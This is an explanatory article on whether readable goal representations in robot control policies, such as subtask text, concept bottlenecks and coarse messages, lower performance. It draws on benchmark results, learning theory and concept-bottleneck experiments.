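# Transparency and Performance in Embodied AI: Do Readable Goal Representations Cost Capability?

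## What a robot's goal is and where it can be read

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls machines acting in the physical world, such as robot arms, drones and self-driving cars. Many of these machines now run on learned controllers, which are neural networks that turn camera images into motor commands. Instead of writing rules, engineers train the networks on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. A trained network usually has no place where an engineer can look up its target, as a hand-written controller does. Researchers have therefore built systems that express their goals in words, pictures or plotted paths. They can measure whether this makes a machine worse at its job, but the answer depends on how they define its goal and what they count as worse.

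In a typical test task, a simulated arm stands over some groceries and receives the instruction "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". The arm's *policy* is the function that maps what it observes (camera images and the angles of its joints) to what it does next. In current systems the policy is often a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a network first trained on web data to connect images with text, then trained further to output robot actions. Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, brought the approach to prominence. Lee (2026) compares RT-2's place in robotics to that of GPT-3 among language models in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*.

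The usual training recipe is imitation. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write it as a search for the network parameters θ that make the actions in a set D of demonstrations as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time t, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions that the policy predicts at once. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced chunking to robot learning to reduce compounding error, where one slightly wrong movement puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covers and the next movement is likely to be worse.

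Large language models are slow, so many VLAs use an *action expert*, a smaller network that reads the language model's internal state and produces the motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose vision-language part has 4 billion parameters and whose action expert has 860 million. The expert produces motor commands in chunks of 50 steps, which is one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before switching to a new chunk.

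### Where the goal can sit

An instruction such as "put away the dishes" gives the robot's overall goal, but it covers several minutes of work, and some policies break it into subtasks themselves. The π0.5 model first generates a subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes an action chunk from that text and the camera images. The subtask text is an *interface*, the representation that one part of a control system passes to the next.

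Verbal instructions can omit details the robot needs. Ai and colleagues point out that "Open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. Their model can therefore also receive target images, generated by a separate network, that show what each camera should see a few seconds later. One prompt can include the overall task, the current subtask and the target images, and the policy can run with any subset of them. For a drone or a car, the natural equivalent is a planned path, a list of points that the vehicle should pass through.

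A person can inspect all of these. But the action expert takes as input the larger network's activations, which are long vectors of unlabeled numbers. These vectors encode, in some form, whatever the network has inferred about the soup and the basket, and some systems are designed to do their intermediate computation in such vectors instead of words (*latent reasoning*). The goal may also not be represented separately anywhere. A policy may only have learned to move the arm left and close the gripper in scenes like this one. An observer would describe the arm as trying to get the soup into the basket, but no part of the network would represent that outcome.

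Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *LIBERO-Plus*, which tested a group of VLAs from 2024 and 2025. They kept the scene the same but changed the object named in the instruction, along with the criterion for success. The success rate fell nearly to zero. In most of the runs they examined, the arm went for the object that had been the target in that scene during training. Told to fetch the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup, and told to fetch the tomato sauce, it picked up the butter. When they left the instruction blank, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking up a single object, but significantly worse on long tasks.

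The goal a person gives a robot can differ from the goal its policy pursues, meaning the outcome its behaviour tends towards. This happens when the robot always does the same thing in a given scene in its training data. The instruction then adds no information to the images, so the network can learn to imitate the behaviour without using it. The problem can be reduced. When Ai and colleagues asked their robot to put the trash in the bin for dishes and the dishes in the trash, the reverse of everything in its training data, π0.7 complied far more often than its predecessors.

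### Three ways of making a goal readable

A designer can build readability into the architecture. The strictest version is a chain in which each stage sees only the stage before it: the observation produces a description, the description a decision, the decision an action. A *concept bottleneck* works on this principle, with a layer whose units stand for named concepts and through which all information to the action must pass. π0.5 has a much looser constraint. With $\hat\ell$ for the subtask text, its designers split the policy into two factors:

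$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H},\hat\ell\mid o_t,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell\mid o_t,\ell)$$

The action factor does not include the original instruction $\ell$, so the instruction can affect the movement only through the subtask the model writes. Both factors include the observation $o_t$.

Another option is to keep the architecture unchanged and add a term to the training objective. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss to the usual action loss. This second loss has an adjustable weight and trains the network to predict a written description of the scene and plan, along with a tokenised copy of the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward instead. A second network, the critic, checks whether a driving policy's scene description, justification, stated manoeuvre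 and trajectory agree with one another, and training favours policies that pass. In practice, designers combine changes to the architecture with changes to training. For example, π0.5 needed human annotators to label subtasks before it could learn to write them.

The remaining option is to train the policy without requiring a readable goal and analyse it afterwards. An analyst can plot which parts of an image the network attends to, or train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts some quantity a person understands from the network's internal activity. The analyst can also intervene, for instance by blurring patches of the image and measuring how much the action changes. These methods leave the network's parameters unchanged, so the robot performs exactly as it did before. The drawback is that the network may not contain a readable goal, since nothing in its training required one. Even if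 a probe finds one, that doesn't show that the network uses it, a general limitation of probes that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Embodied Interpretability*.

Architectural constraints and training terms, by contrast, change the policy the robot learns, and may make it worse or better. Whether readable goals reduce capability therefore depends on these two methods.

### Readable and faithful

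A goal is *readable* if a person can understand it without further analysis. It is *faithful* if it causes the robot's action, so that changing the goal changes the action to match. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a driving policy writes "lane keeping" and then outputs a trajectory. If someone overwrites the text with "turn right", a faithful policy must output a right turn. They distinguish faithfulness from functional reasoning, their term for text that improves performance. Text can be functional without being faithful, since learning to write it may improve the network in ways that don't depend on reading the text back.

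The usual obstacle to faithfulness is a *bypass*, a route by which information reaches the action without passing through the readable representation. The π0.5 equation contains one, because the camera images feed directly into the action. If a scene strongly suggests one action, the robot could take it regardless of the subtask text. The equation allows this, but only an experiment can show whether it happens. In Lu and colleagues' TacitVLA, the bypass is total by design. The network learns to write out its reasoning, but a mask prevents the action expert from attending to the text written at the current step. Deleting that text would therefore leave the action unchanged, even when the text is sensible and the action is correct.

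Some bypasses supply information that the arm needs. "Pick up the plate" gives the arm no coordinates, so it could not find the plate without the images. Closing the bypass completely would require a readable representation that contains all the geometry needed for the movement. If readability reduces capability at all, we would expect to see the reduction here. A reader also can't detect a bypass by checking that the robot's text matches its actions. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own consistency score, since a policy could produce perfectly consistent text while computing its actions by another path.

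### Measures of performance

*Success rate* is the share of attempts that complete the task, so measuring it requires a definition of "complete". *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, gives each task a formula that the simulator can check. "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it" becomes Open(drawer) and In(bowl, drawer), and the episode stops once both hold. This formula is about as readable as a goal can be, but it is used for scoring and is never given to the policy.

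*Return* is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects over an episode. In LIBERO, a policy is rewarded only when the goal formula becomes true, so the return is 1 or 0 and its average is the success rate. Elsewhere, designers give graded rewards for progress or smoothness, and the return then gives more information about how well the robot did the task. In racing, the natural measure is *lap time*, the number of seconds a drone or car takes to complete one circuit, though it means little without the crash rate.

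For driving, many studies report *displacement error*, the average distance between the points of the predicted path and those of the path that a human driver took:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\lVert a_k-a_k^{*}\rVert_2$$

Some versions of displacement error use only the best of several sampled paths. The measure is easy to compute because the policy doesn't have to drive, but it counts a different, equally safe path as an error and doesn't test how the policy handles the results of its own mistakes. Closed-loop tests, in which a simulated car follows the policy's output, can give a rather different impression. When Lu and colleagues added written reasoning to the training of a driving policy that doesn't use the text to choose its actions, displacement error fell only from 1.17 to 1.12 metres, while the closed-loop score rose from 46.4% to 52.5%.

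*Latency* is the time from an observation until the action based on it is ready. For a policy that writes before it acts, latency includes the time to generate the text and compute the action. On LIBERO, Lu and colleagues measured a latency of 147 milliseconds without the text and 495 milliseconds with it, while the arm needed a new chunk of actions every 250 milliseconds. A simulator can pause while the network computes, so a policy that is too slow for a real arm may still have a high success rate in simulation.

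The last measure is success under changed conditions, such as a moved camera, different lighting, or a new starting pose. It is the best available guide to whether a policy has learned the task or only how to pass the test. The usual benchmark for manipulation is LIBERO-Plus.

### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks vary the spatial arrangement, the objects and the goals, respectively. The other 100 tasks mix all three kinds of variation, and ten long tasks among them form a fourth suite. VLA researchers have mostly dropped the lifelong part. They train on the demonstrations for the four ten-task suites and count successes, typically over 2,000 attempts. In 2023, policies given an encoding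 of the task description did no better than policies given an encoding of the task's ID, an early warning that policies might not be using the meaning of the description.

LIBERO-Plus alters the same 40 tasks in seven ways: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, and kept 10,030. Some models did much worse after these changes. In the first experiments, the success rate of π0, an ancestor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved, and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

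Two later evaluations show that scores on the two benchmarks still differ widely. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the policy ABot-M0 on both without further training, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports one of the highest LIBERO-Plus scores so far. The table compares these results with those of earlier models and the three policies of the TacitVLA study, which share an architecture but differ in their use of written reasoning. It gives success rates in per cent.

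| Policy | Source | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 69.6 |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 80.0 |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 87.8 |
| No reasoning text in training | Lu and colleagues | 98.5 | 67.6 |
| Action reads the text | Lu and colleagues | 98.1 | 73.5 |
| Text in training, action never reads it | Lu and colleagues | 98.6 | 72.9 |

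The language category in LIBERO-Plus rewords the instruction but keeps the goal, so a policy that ignores language altogether passes it easily. Only a test that changes the goal, as in the butter and soup experiment, would reveal that the policy ignores language. Scores also depend on training data. Fei and colleagues raised one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5% by training it on altered scenes of the same general kind as the benchmark's, so comparing policies is fair only if they trained on the same demonstrations.

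The seven policies score within 4.4 points of one another on the original LIBERO but spread over 34 points on LIBERO-Plus. The narrow range on LIBERO makes it hard to tell whether readability reduces performance. A policy that succeeds 98.5% of the time fails 30 times in 2,000 attempts, and a half-point drop would add only ten failures. That drop could be chance, since two equally skilled policies at that level would differ by up to three-quarters of a point in 19 out of 20 such comparisons. More attempts would narrow this margin, but a saturated benchmark would still lack cases hard enough for the weaker policy to fail. In the TacitVLA study, the policy that wrote and read its reasoning scored 0.4 points lower on LIBERO than the policy trained without any, which could be a small loss or noise. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored 5.9 points higher.

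## Why a readability constraint can lower, preserve or raise performance

Learning theory gives reasons to expect both losses and gains like those in the TacitVLA study. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) addressed a dispute over whether interpretable models are less accurate. There was no agreed definition of "interpretable", and they left it open. In their model, someone judges, without consulting the training data, whether each classifier that a learning algorithm could output is interpretable. The algorithm must then choose from those judged interpretable.

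### Approximation error and estimation error

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers available to the algorithm and $\mathcal{H}_I$ the subset that people find interpretable. The risk $R(h)$ is the probability that classifier $h$ gives a new example the wrong label. If the algorithm picks $\hat h$ from $\mathcal{H}$ after seeing $m$ training examples, the risk has two parts:

$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

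The *approximation error* is the risk of the best classifier in the set. The algorithm cannot determine which classifier that is, so it picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the training examples. The *estimation error* is the extra risk that comes from choosing based on these limited examples.

Restricting the choice to $\mathcal{H}_I$ can't lower the approximation error, since the best interpretable classifier was already available in $\mathcal{H}$. The error stays the same if some interpretable classifier is as good as the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, and rises otherwise.

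The estimation error, however, can fall. Suppose that for every classifier in the set, the share of mistakes in training differs from the true risk by at most Δ. The algorithm's pick may look better than it is by Δ, and the best classifier may look worse than it is by Δ, so the pick is at most 2Δ worse than the best. Removing classifiers from the set can shrink Δ but never increase it. A standard result puts Δ, with probability at least $1-\delta$, below a constant times

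$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $d$, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest group of inputs to which the classifiers can assign every possible combination of labels. A subset never has a larger $d$ than the full set.

This argument lowers an upper bound on the estimation error, but not necessarily the error itself. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a constraint can even increase both the estimation error and the approximation error. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains a nearly perfect classifier, the estimation error may shrink in proportion to $d/m$, much faster than $\sqrt{d/m}$. With $d=100$ and 10,000 examples, that gives 0.01, ignoring constants. If the interpretable subset has $d=25$ but no nearly perfect classifier, the slower rate applies and gives $\sqrt{25/10{,}000}=0.05$, and the approximation error is also higher.

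The net effect depends on whether the constraint raises approximation error more than it lowers estimation error. When data are plentiful relative to the capacity of $\mathcal{H}$, estimation error is small with or without the constraint, so the constraint either lowers performance or makes no visible difference. When data are scarcer, the fall in estimation error may equal or exceed the rise in approximation error. This assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. LIBERO-Plus is designed to break that assumption, so a gain there isn't a direct measurement of lower estimation error.

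Requiring a readable answer can also make learning take more computation. Consider a yes-or-no rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Such a rule is easy to read, but no algorithm that must give its answer in this form can reliably learn one in time polynomial in the number of variables $n$, unless two complexity classes called RP and NP are equal, which most specialists doubt. The task becomes easy if the algorithm may write its answer differently. Every such rule is equivalent to a long list of three-way alternatives, "u or v or w", all of which must hold. The algorithm can start with all $(2n)^3$ possible triples and strike out each one that fails on a positive example. For 20 variables it starts with 64,000 triples, and the list that remains may classify perfectly but be too long for a person to follow. The readable form therefore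 takes more computing time to learn, but it needs fewer examples, on the order of $n$ instead of $n^3$.

Messages made of words cause a related difficulty in training neural networks. Training adjusts a network in small steps, but a word cannot change gradually from "left" to "right". Designers often avoid this problem by giving the network the correct words during training, as with π0.5's human-labelled subtasks.

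### When the action depends only on a message

The theory so far covers a single decision, but a robot makes many in a row. If the robot turns each observation $o$ into a readable message $m=g(o)$ and chooses its action from $m$ alone, it takes the same action in any two situations that produce the same message. This doesn't affect performance if one action suits both situations, but it lowers performance if they need different ones.

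Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, put a limit on the loss. They assume a finite Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. $V^*(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$. Their scheme merges two states only if their $Q^*$ values differ by at most ε for every action. It then finds the best policy for the merged problem and runs it in the original one. Writing $V^g$ for the value of that policy, they prove that in every state

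$$V^*(s)-V^{g}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In the proof, merging shifts the apparent value of each action by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that chooses by these shifted values loses at most twice that amount in one decision. It can repeat this loss at every step, and summing the discounted losses introduces the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The bound is loose. At γ = 0.95, which Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, it equals 800ε, while no policy can collect more than 20 in total, so it is informative only for ε below 0.025. Their simulations often lost less value than the bound allows. In a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide, with a reward for reaching the top, only the row matters, so merging the cells in each row reduces 40 states to 10 with no loss. In another simulation, a taxi had to deliver passengers, and merging states lost no value up to an ε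 of about 0.025, after which the value dropped sharply. The taxi earned its reward only by completing the job, and beyond that point the merged states left out information it needed. In a random environment with many near-optimal policies, the value declined gradually. Most manipulation benchmarks resemble the taxi, since the robot scores only if it finishes. A message that leaves out one necessary detail could therefore reduce the success rate from high to near zero.

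Many robots use goals in a looser way, with a high-level policy that sets a goal and a low-level policy that tries to reach it while observing everything. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this arrangement. The high level picks a new goal every $c$ steps. Their condition is that for any behaviour the low level could carry out over those steps, some goal must exist that makes it produce nearly the same outcomes. They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. If the mismatch, averaged over the $c$ steps with most of the weight on the last when γ is close to 1, never exceeds ε, then the loss compared with the best choice among all those behaviours is at most

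$$\frac{2\gamma\,R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^c)}$$

This assumes that rewards depend only on the state and never exceed $R_{\max}$ in size, and that the high level uses its goals optimally. The condition concerns only effects, so a goal need not describe how to move each joint if the low level can work that out. A weakness for robotics is that total variation treats any two distinct deterministic outcomes as completely different. An arm that stops a millimetre from its target has the maximum mismatch of 1, even when the millimetre is harmless.

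Nachum and colleagues' experiments favour readable goals more than their theory does. In most of them, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze, push a block aside or drop it into a gap to make a bridge. The robot performed best when its goals were x and y coordinates, which anyone could mark on a floor plan. The researchers treated these goals as an ideal because a person who knew the task had chosen them. Most systems that learned their own goal representation, or used the whole observation as the goal, made no progress in 10 million training steps. Outside the simplest environments, only the method built on the theory performed nearly as well as the coordinates, and when the researchers plotted the representation it had learned in the maze, it roughly matched x and y. Two numbers were enough for a goal because the low-level controller still received the position of every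 limb through a bypass, without which the robot could not have walked.

### An illustration: a gripper and K bins

A small invented example puts the costs and gains side by side. An object lies somewhere along an 80 mm line, with every position equally likely. A readable message names one of $K$ equal bins, and the gripper moves to the centre of that bin. The grasp works if the gripper is within 10 mm of the object on either side. Each bin is $80/K$ mm wide and the gripper can cover 20 mm of it, so

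$$P(\text{success})=\min\left(1,\frac{K}{4}\right)$$

One bin gives 25% success, two give 50%, three 75% and four 100%, so a fifth would add nothing. The number of bins needed depends on the precision the task requires. A tolerance of 2 mm, as for pushing a plug into a socket, would take 20 bins. Extra dimensions multiply the count, so two position coordinates and an angle, with four bins each, would need 64 different messages.

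The four-bin case also shows that the bound for merged states can be uninformative even when merging loses no performance. Suppose two objects lie at opposite ends of the same bin. Moving the gripper to the left edge succeeds with one and fails with the other, so their $Q^*$ values differ by 1 for that action and the bound guarantees nothing. The message still loses no performance, because moving to the centre works for both. Control is lossless if all situations with the same message share one good action.

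Feeding the camera image to the gripper along with the message would restore full success at any $K$. Even with $K=1$, where the message is always the same, the robot would pick up every object. But the image would bypass the message, and a person reading the message would learn nothing about where the gripper was going.

So far the message has only lowered performance or left it unchanged. It can raise performance when the robot has to learn from demonstrations. Suppose that each of 20 demonstrations shows an object at a random position against one of 20 equally likely backgrounds. A policy that receives only the four-bin message has four cases to learn. The chance that a given bin never comes up is $(3/4)^{20}$, or 0.3%, so the demonstrations cover all four with a probability of at least 98.7%. A policy that receives the image and treats each combination of bin and background as separate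 has 80 cases to learn, and on average the demonstrations cover only $1-(79/80)^{20}$ of them, about 22%. If it moves to the centre of a random bin whenever a case is new, the average success rates in per cent are as follows.

| What the action depends on | 20 demonstrations | 240 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Image, with 80 separate cases | 42 | 96 |
| Two-bin message | 50 | 50 |
| Four-bin message | over 99 | 100 |

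The two-bin message raises performance when demonstrations are scarce but lowers it severely when they are plentiful. Its approximation error stays at 50% however much data there is, while more data steadily reduce the estimation error of the policy that uses the image. The four-bin message has no approximation error, so it continues to outperform the image policy as data increase, though its lead shrinks to a few points.

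Two assumptions in this example overstate the benefit of the message. Real networks treat similar backgrounds alike, so they would do better than 42%. More importantly, the example assumes that a correct message is always available. Some network has to look at the image and name the bin, and if it learned to do so from the same 20 demonstrations, it would face the same 80 cases. The estimation error would move from the gripper to the network that writes the message. Performance would improve only if the network learned which visual differences to ignore from another source, such as human labels or pretraining on web images. Vision-language-action models have such pretraining, so words are a more promising interface for them than for a network trained from scratch.

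### Why no trade-off need exist

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) considers all the models whose loss is within a small margin of the best. Requiring interpretability lowers predictive performance only if none of these models is interpretable. We can't tell from the definition of interpretability whether one is, because that depends on the task and the available models.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that interpretable models as accurate as black boxes often exist, and that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, relies on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more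 than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms. Readability can also raise performance by exposing errors in the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset. The team achieved much larger improvements by reading the models and correcting the data errors they found.

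Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a reason why accurate simple models might be common. They call the set of nearly best models the *Rashomon set*. A larger set is more likely to include models with other desirable properties. They prove that the set contains simple models if the loss changes smoothly from one model to the next and every good complex model has a simple one close to it. The larger the set, the more simple models the theorem guarantees. In an artificial example where 1% of 100,000 models are good, a simpler class of 526 models drawn at random from the 100,000 has a more than 99% chance of containing a good one. Real classes of simple models aren't random samples, and Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify.

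It is unclear how much of this applies to robots. Rudin's claim is strongest for data that already come as meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests, whereas a robot receives pixels. For image recognition, Rudin cites networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and perform about as well as the ordinary networks they were derived from, but says that interpretability is much harder to define there. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, found that noisier datasets tend to produce larger Rashomon sets, relative to all the models considered, and used this to explain why simple models do well in fields like lending and criminal justice. That explanation may apply less to robots, because whether a grasp succeeds is much more predictable than whether a person will reoffend. The overall argument may fit the later part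 of a robot's controller best. After a network has done the difficult, unreadable work of identifying which bin holds the object, the rest of the decision fits in a four-line table.

There is an informal test for a large Rashomon set, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends: train many different kinds of model and see whether they perform alike. The seven policies compared earlier perform alike on LIBERO but not on LIBERO-Plus. They are also all large neural networks, and the test calls for methods as different as decision trees and logistic regression. (The measured cost of using trees and named concepts for control is a separate question.)

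Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, showed that control policies can behave identically and still differ internally. They trained networks on the same expert data from different random starting points. Because chance affects each run, comparing a few runs wouldn't have been enough, so they used a program that computes every state a policy can reach and with what probability. Some policies matched exactly on this measure, but the importance rankings of their input features differed. The same good behaviour can therefore come from different internal structures, and one of these might be readable, though the experiment didn't test whether any were. The method also needs an explicit model of the environment with a manageable number of states, which nobody has for a robot arm with a camera.

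### Accumulating errors and delay

A Rashomon set groups models by their loss on recorded data. For a classifier, nearly equal loss means nearly equal usefulness, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. A robot's actions determine what it sees next, so two robot policies with nearly equal loss can differ greatly in how well they perform. If a task requires 50 independent decisions to all succeed, a policy with a 99% success rate per decision completes the task 61% of the time, while one with a 98% rate completes it 36% of the time.

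Under continuous control the problem can be far worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied smooth, deterministic experts in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. They constructed cases in which any smooth, deterministic imitator that uses only the current state makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the expert behaviour for one would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually beat every learned policy. Two models, one readable and one not, could therefore both belong to the Rashomon set and perform very differently on a robot.

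"Simple" in this theorem means smooth and without memory, which has little to do with whether a person can read the robot's goal. In the experiments of Simchowitz and colleagues, policies that generate actions by diffusion, which gradually refines them through a randomised process, did better than plain imitation, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent the blow-up in error, as long as the expert's corrections keep the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on the same lower bounds to study chunking and deliberately exploratory data. These remedies don't require changing how the goal is represented, so a robot can use chunking and exploratory data and still take its goal from a readable message.

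Dividing actions into bins, as in the gripper example, need not cause an exponential loss either. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives an upper bound that grows with the square of the number of steps and includes error from both limited data and rounding to bins. The bound requires stable dynamics and a smoothness condition on the binned policies. Under such a bound, doubling the length of a task could quadruple the error, so coarse bins could still cause substantial error in long tasks.

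A coarse message can also be sufficient if the robot has time to send another one. Suppose the gripper starts in the middle of the 80 mm line and the only messages are "left" and "right". After the first message, it moves to the centre of the correct half and is at most 20 mm off. After the second, it moves 10 mm further in the stated direction and is at most 10 mm off, so every grasp succeeds. Two rounds with two possible words therefore locate the object as precisely as one message with four bins, provided the object stays where it is.

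If the object moves, latency adds an error that is neither approximation error nor estimation error. Suppose the object slides at 50 mm per second and the gripper doesn't anticipate the motion. The TacitVLA policies have latencies of about 0.15 seconds without written reasoning and 0.5 seconds with it, so the object would travel about 7.5 mm or 25 mm before the gripper responded. With a 10 mm tolerance, the faster policy could still guarantee a grasp if its message used 16 bins instead of four, since the bin would then add at most 2.5 mm of error. The slower policy couldn't guarantee a grasp with any number of bins, because the object's travel alone would exceed the tolerance.

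## Policies built from named concepts, trees and small circuits

The four-bin message that guided the gripper is a small concept bottleneck, with one concept and four possible values. Larger bottlenecks hold several concepts, and a network must learn to estimate their values from the robot's observations. Researchers have built such policies mostly for games and simulated robots, where they are easy to compare with ordinary networks. Some researchers also replace the part that chooses the action with something a person can work through by hand, such as a short formula or a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

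### Training a concept bottleneck

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, split a policy into two functions. One turns the observation $o$ into concept estimates $\hat c$, and the other chooses the action $a$ from those estimates alone:

$$\hat c=f(o),\qquad a\sim\pi^{\text{act}}(\cdot\mid\hat c)$$

In one test environment, two simulated cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. The concepts include each cook's position and orientation, whether it is holding a tomato, a dish or a soup, and how far the pot has cooked. The training loss adds two terms:

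$$L=L_{RL}+\lambda L_C$$

$L_{RL}$ is the loss of a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. Grupen used PPO, a standard algorithm, and called its combination with the concept loss $L_C$ ConceptPPO. $L_C$ sums the errors in the agent's concept predictions, using squared error for a position and log loss for a yes-or-no concept. The simulator supplies the correct values, and λ sets the weight of $L_C$. Concept errors don't affect the reward, so an agent earns no extra reward by avoiding situations where the concepts are hard to predict.

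Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ between 0.01 and 10. The policies earned as much reward as PPO without the concept loss up to λ = 0.5. Their reward declined above λ = 0.75 and fell to zero at λ = 5 and above in every kitchen except the easiest, where each cook has its own supplies and no obstacles.

This happens because training moves the network's weights in a direction set by the gradient $\nabla L_{RL}+\lambda\nabla L_C$, whose two parts can conflict. Suppose that for one weight in $f$ the reward term alone would give a step of +1 and the concept term, before it is multiplied by λ, a step of −0.5. At λ = 0.5 the weight moves by +0.75, at λ = 2 it doesn't move, and at λ = 10 it moves by −4, opposite to the step the reward term alone would give.

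This failure comes from training, not approximation error. If the concepts contain everything the task requires, some choice of weights lets the network predict them all correctly and act well, whatever the value of λ, but a large λ prevents training from finding it. A designer who tries only one value of λ may therefore blame the bottleneck for a drop in performance that a smaller value would remove.

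The baseline in this sweep had the same architecture as the concept policies, including the narrow middle layer, and lacked only the concept loss. The sweep therefore measures how giving the layer's units fixed meanings affects performance. A network without the narrow layer might have done better than both the baseline and the concept policies.

### Leakage

A concept unit outputs a number. If the unit for "holding soup" outputs 0.91 in one situation and 0.97 in another, a person reads "yes" both times, but the action network can respond differently to each value. This is *leakage*, in which concept units carry information beyond what their names describe. Training for reward encourages it, because the reward gradient passes back through the action network and adjusts the concept units in whatever way increases reward. A small λ penalises these adjustments only lightly, so the settings that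 best preserve reward also allow the most leakage.

Grupen tested for leakage in Clean Up, a game in which several agents deal with pollution and apples, by replacing all of an agent's concept estimates with the true values from the simulator at every step. This removes any hidden information from the estimates. The reward fell slightly, so there was some leakage, though apparently not much. However, the true values also correct ordinary mistakes, which should raise the reward, so the two effects may have partly cancelled. Grupen also stopped the reward gradient from reaching the concept units. In the easiest kitchen, the agents earned about as much as before, so they hadn't needed leakage to do well there.

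### Fewer labels, and relations between objects

A simulator can label every concept at every step for free. Elsewhere a person or another model would have to do it, and reinforcement learning runs for millions of steps. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels by being selective about what to label. The current policy collects observations, of which their program keeps a random sample, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Several separately trained concept networks then predict the concepts in each observation, and the labeller receives those on which the networks disagree most. For a concept with discrete values, disagreement is the share of the $N$ networks $\tilde g_i$ that don't give the most common answer:

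$$\alpha(s)=1-\max_{c}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tilde g_i(s)=c]$$

If three out of five networks answer "door open" and the others "door closed", the score is 0.4. The program trains the policy's concept network on the new labels, then freezes it and trains only the action network for reward. Freezing prevents the reward from altering the concept units, which is the main way leakage occurs. The improved policy then collects new observations, because a better policy reaches situations that a weaker one never does. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the full method earned 100% of the maximum reward, while using all the labels in a single round earned 53%.

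Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on the pole task, two grid worlds and the Atari games Boxing and Pong, all with images as input. It needed between 300 and 5,000 labels, while an earlier method that labels every step used 1 to 15 million. Both earned nearly 100% of the reward that PPO earned when it received the true concepts directly. The scores show that a few thousand labels are enough to learn the concepts, but they don't show whether an unconstrained network playing from pixels would have done better.

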